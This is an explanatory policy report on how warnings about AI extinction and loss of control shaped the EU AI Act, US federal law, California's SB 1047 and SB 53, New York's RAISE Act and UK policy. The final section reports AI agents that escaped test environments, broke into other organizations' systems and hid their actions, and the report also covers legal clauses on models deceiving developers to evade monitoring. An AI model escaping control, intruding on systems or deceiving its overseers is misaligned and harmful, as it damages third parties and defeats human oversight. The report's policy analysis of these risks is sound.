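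### How "human intent" got into a recital

The EU AI Act comes closest to mentioning superintelligence in one long sentence of *Recital 110*. The sentence lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", beginning with deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It continues with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also covers bias, discrimination, disinformation, privacy and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

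The phrase about control came from abroad, and the same words appear in the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit on 1 November 2023. Most of the rest of the list, including the item on self-replication, closely follows a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments had published two days earlier. The EU had agreed to both texts, so its negotiators could copy them without reopening an argument about extinction.

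The clearest path from the warnings of 2023 into the text of the EU AI Act ran through the Bletchley Park summit. The open letters came in the spring, and Sunak announced the summit in June, when extinction was in the headlines. The summit produced a cautious diplomatic sentence about control of AI, and within months its wording was in a recital of the Act. EU lawmakers could adopt it without being convinced that machines might take over. The recital is not binding, but it gave the drafters of the Code of Practice a legal basis for making loss of control one of the risks that companies must always assess.

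The table shows who or what was probably responsible for each part of the rules, and what the Act would have contained if nobody had talked about extinction.

| Provision | Main cause | Without talk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Writers, artists and publishers, after generative AI spread | Almost certainly the same |
| Information for companies that build on a model | The gap that the Future of Life Institute and others noticed in 2021; dependence on a few large suppliers | Almost certainly the same |
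| Lighter rules for open-source models | Competition, including a wish to help European developers | Very probably the same |
| Upper tier with testing and incident reports | ChatGPT, a compromise between the Parliament and the member states, and the warnings of 2023 | Probably there, perhaps in a weaker form |
| Control and self-replication in recital 110 | The Bletchley declaration and the G7 code | Almost certainly absent |

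The influence of the warnings is hardest to judge for the upper tier. The member states had agreed on some duties for general-purpose AI by late 2022, and the EU already had stricter rules for the largest online platforms, so a stricter tier for the largest models was an obvious idea. Gabriele Mazzini blamed the alarm, but he was describing the same weeks in which ChatGPT gained 100 million users, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

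Commercial interests also shaped the text, including its open-source rules. Gstrein and colleagues mention rumors that negotiators wanted the open-source exemption partly to favor European companies such as Mistral AI. A government that believed the extinction warnings would have had reason to be stricter with open models, because nobody can recall one after release. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the negotiators made concessions to both commercial and safety concerns.

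### "Existential risk" in US federal law

Congress addressed human extinction in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of the 2022 defense bill. The Act took effect on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release. In the US Code, existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than the usual definition, which also includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

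The Act's examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, but they do not name AI. An earlier Senate text defined the threats as ones that could "lead to human extinction". Congress dropped those words from that definition but kept the separate definition of existential risk.

The duties apply to the government, not to AI companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security must coordinate an assessment with more than a dozen departments and agencies, and send Congress a report with expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The department must also add annexes to federal emergency plans on how to feed and protect civilians after a catastrophe.

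Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the first assessment at the RAND Corporation and covered AI as one of six hazards. The report was due by December 2023 but came out around the end of October 2024, roughly ten months late, according to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*. The next one is due in 2033. Several forecasts that members of Congress have heard put superintelligence well before then, so a legislator who wanted current estimates would have to ask for them separately.

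Talk of superintelligent AI probably made no difference to this law. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, which supported an early version from Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, made its case with pandemics and climate change. Congress had just lived through a pandemic. The broader idea of existential risk clearly mattered, since the definition could not have been written without it, but the phrase about emerging technologies would cover AI even if nobody had been thinking of it.

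### AGI in the defense act for 2026

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, one of the four senators who had asked committees for a better definition of AGI, proposed one in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). The bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" and would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon.

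By December the proposal had become part of the annual defense bill and lost both its name and its definition. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the compromise version, which set up an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The law's text, available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), mentions AGI several times but does not define it, so the officers on the committee will have to decide for themselves what they are preparing for.

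Rounds had asked for "ethical and policy guardrails" on the military's use of AGI and for ideas on how to pay for it, such as loans and advance purchases. The final text drops the financing schemes and adds technical guardrails, the mitigation of risks from systems more advanced than any that exist, and ways for people to override AI. These changes moved the content closer to what people worried about control would want, even though the name became vaguer.

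The committee's obligations are light. Led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it must meet every three months, report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and disband by the end of that year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The Pentagon had to set it up by 1 April 2026, but by 30 June there was no public sign that it had. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require an announcement.

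Basumallik and colleagues also quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A committee that works for an official with that view will find it hard to slow anything down. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee, but Banks was mainly interested in competition with China.

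This provision is about AGI, so it would almost certainly not exist without talk of AGI. Talk of extinction contributed much less. Two of the committee's six tasks concern what America's adversaries might do with advanced AI, and nothing in the section refers to a threat to humanity. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the provision on its website as one of five wins in the bill, so outside campaigners helped, as did senators who worry about China.

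On 29 September 2026 the White House announced a "super intelligence" executive order and an agreement with companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress did not vote on either document, and a later president can revoke the order.

### California and New York

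State legislators went further than Congress. In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener got SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, through both chambers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it covered only the most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener rebuilt the bill around their report, which emphasized transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the new version, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

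New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The table compares it with both California texts, using AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the California columns.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs |
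| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Over 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |
| Wording on control | A model acting "other than at the request of a user"; "escape" of a model's weights | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user"; "loss of control" | A model acting other than at a user's request |
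| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

Penalties changed the most. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm and $300 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the same company would owe at most $1 million per violation, which is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty.

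Wiener also left several of SB 1047's duties out of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Cloud computing companies would have had to check who was buying enough capacity to train such a model. SB 1047 had already been scaled back before the veto. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version describes a Frontier Model Division to oversee the rules, which the final bill replaced with a nine-member board. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the amended bill "light-touch" but admitted that it did not settle all of the industry's objections.

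Yet SB 53 is more explicit than the AI Act about machines escaping control. It names three routes to catastrophe, in which a model evades control, helps with weapons, or commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the dangers from models that they use only internally. The AI Act hardly addresses such models, although Daniel Kokotajlo and others expect superintelligence to emerge among them first.

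The language probably became stronger as the duties became weaker because companies object much less to the words "loss of control" when the consequence is a report and a small fine. California's legislators also noted in their findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 largely turned the companies' existing practice into law.

New York repeated the pattern within a single bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The agreement removed the prohibition on releasing dangerous models and reduced the largest penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law keeps the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It applies from 1 January 2027. Basumallik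 and colleagues describe both states' laws as reporting requirements.

Of the laws covered here, these two are the least likely to have passed without warnings about catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and SB 53 grew out of that bill. Without those warnings, California might still have required companies to publish something about their models, as it has for deepfakes and training data, but not assessments of whether a model could help build a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. It is less clear that the idea of superintelligence mattered. Neither law depends on a machine surpassing people, and a legislator who feared only terrorists and hackers could have voted for almost every clause.

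### Why the UK has no AI statute

The UK Parliament has passed no law on the most powerful AI models. The Conservative government chose to rely on existing regulators. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms, but no bill followed.

The government has never fully explained the delay, but several reasons are plausible. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying a bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, which opposed such rules. In June it reported that they now wanted a more comprehensive bill, which would also cover copyright and so take longer. Peers had spent the intervening months fighting the government over whether AI companies could train on copyrighted work. The industry's access to ministers and the ministers' emphasis on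 competitiveness may also have contributed.

The UK has the AI Security Institute instead of a statute. The institute is part of the science and technology department and cannot fine anyone, delay a release or require a company to hand over a model. In the EU, a company that refuses to cooperate with the AI Office can be fined.

In the UK, the extinction language produced an institute, dating from the Bletchley summit, rather than a law. Neither of the institute's names would suit a body set up to deal with biased hiring software. Without that language, a British government would probably still have created a unit to test AI, as other countries did, but it would have been much smaller and run different tests. It is harder to say whether the language also delayed legislation. When peers asked for a bill, ministers could cite the institute's visible work on the problem, and they did so in every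 Lords exchange of early 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on who has to comply, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

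The first cases may concern loss of control. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The Act may not cover these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exempts the tests. The Commission could cite recital 110, under which systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model", but a recital cannot override an article. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover accidents with unreleased models, the kind that people worried about superintelligence fear most.

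California's law, SB 53, covers internal use. Whether it required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack is uncertain, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The most likely basis for a duty to report is the clause on deception, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI could argue that this happened during a test, and the state could respond that the test was meant to measure hacking, not deceit.

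The state sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. SB 53 would allow at most $1 million per violation, so any larger award would have to be based on another law. Outsiders cannot check how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's emergency services office must publish annual anonymized totals, starting in 2027.
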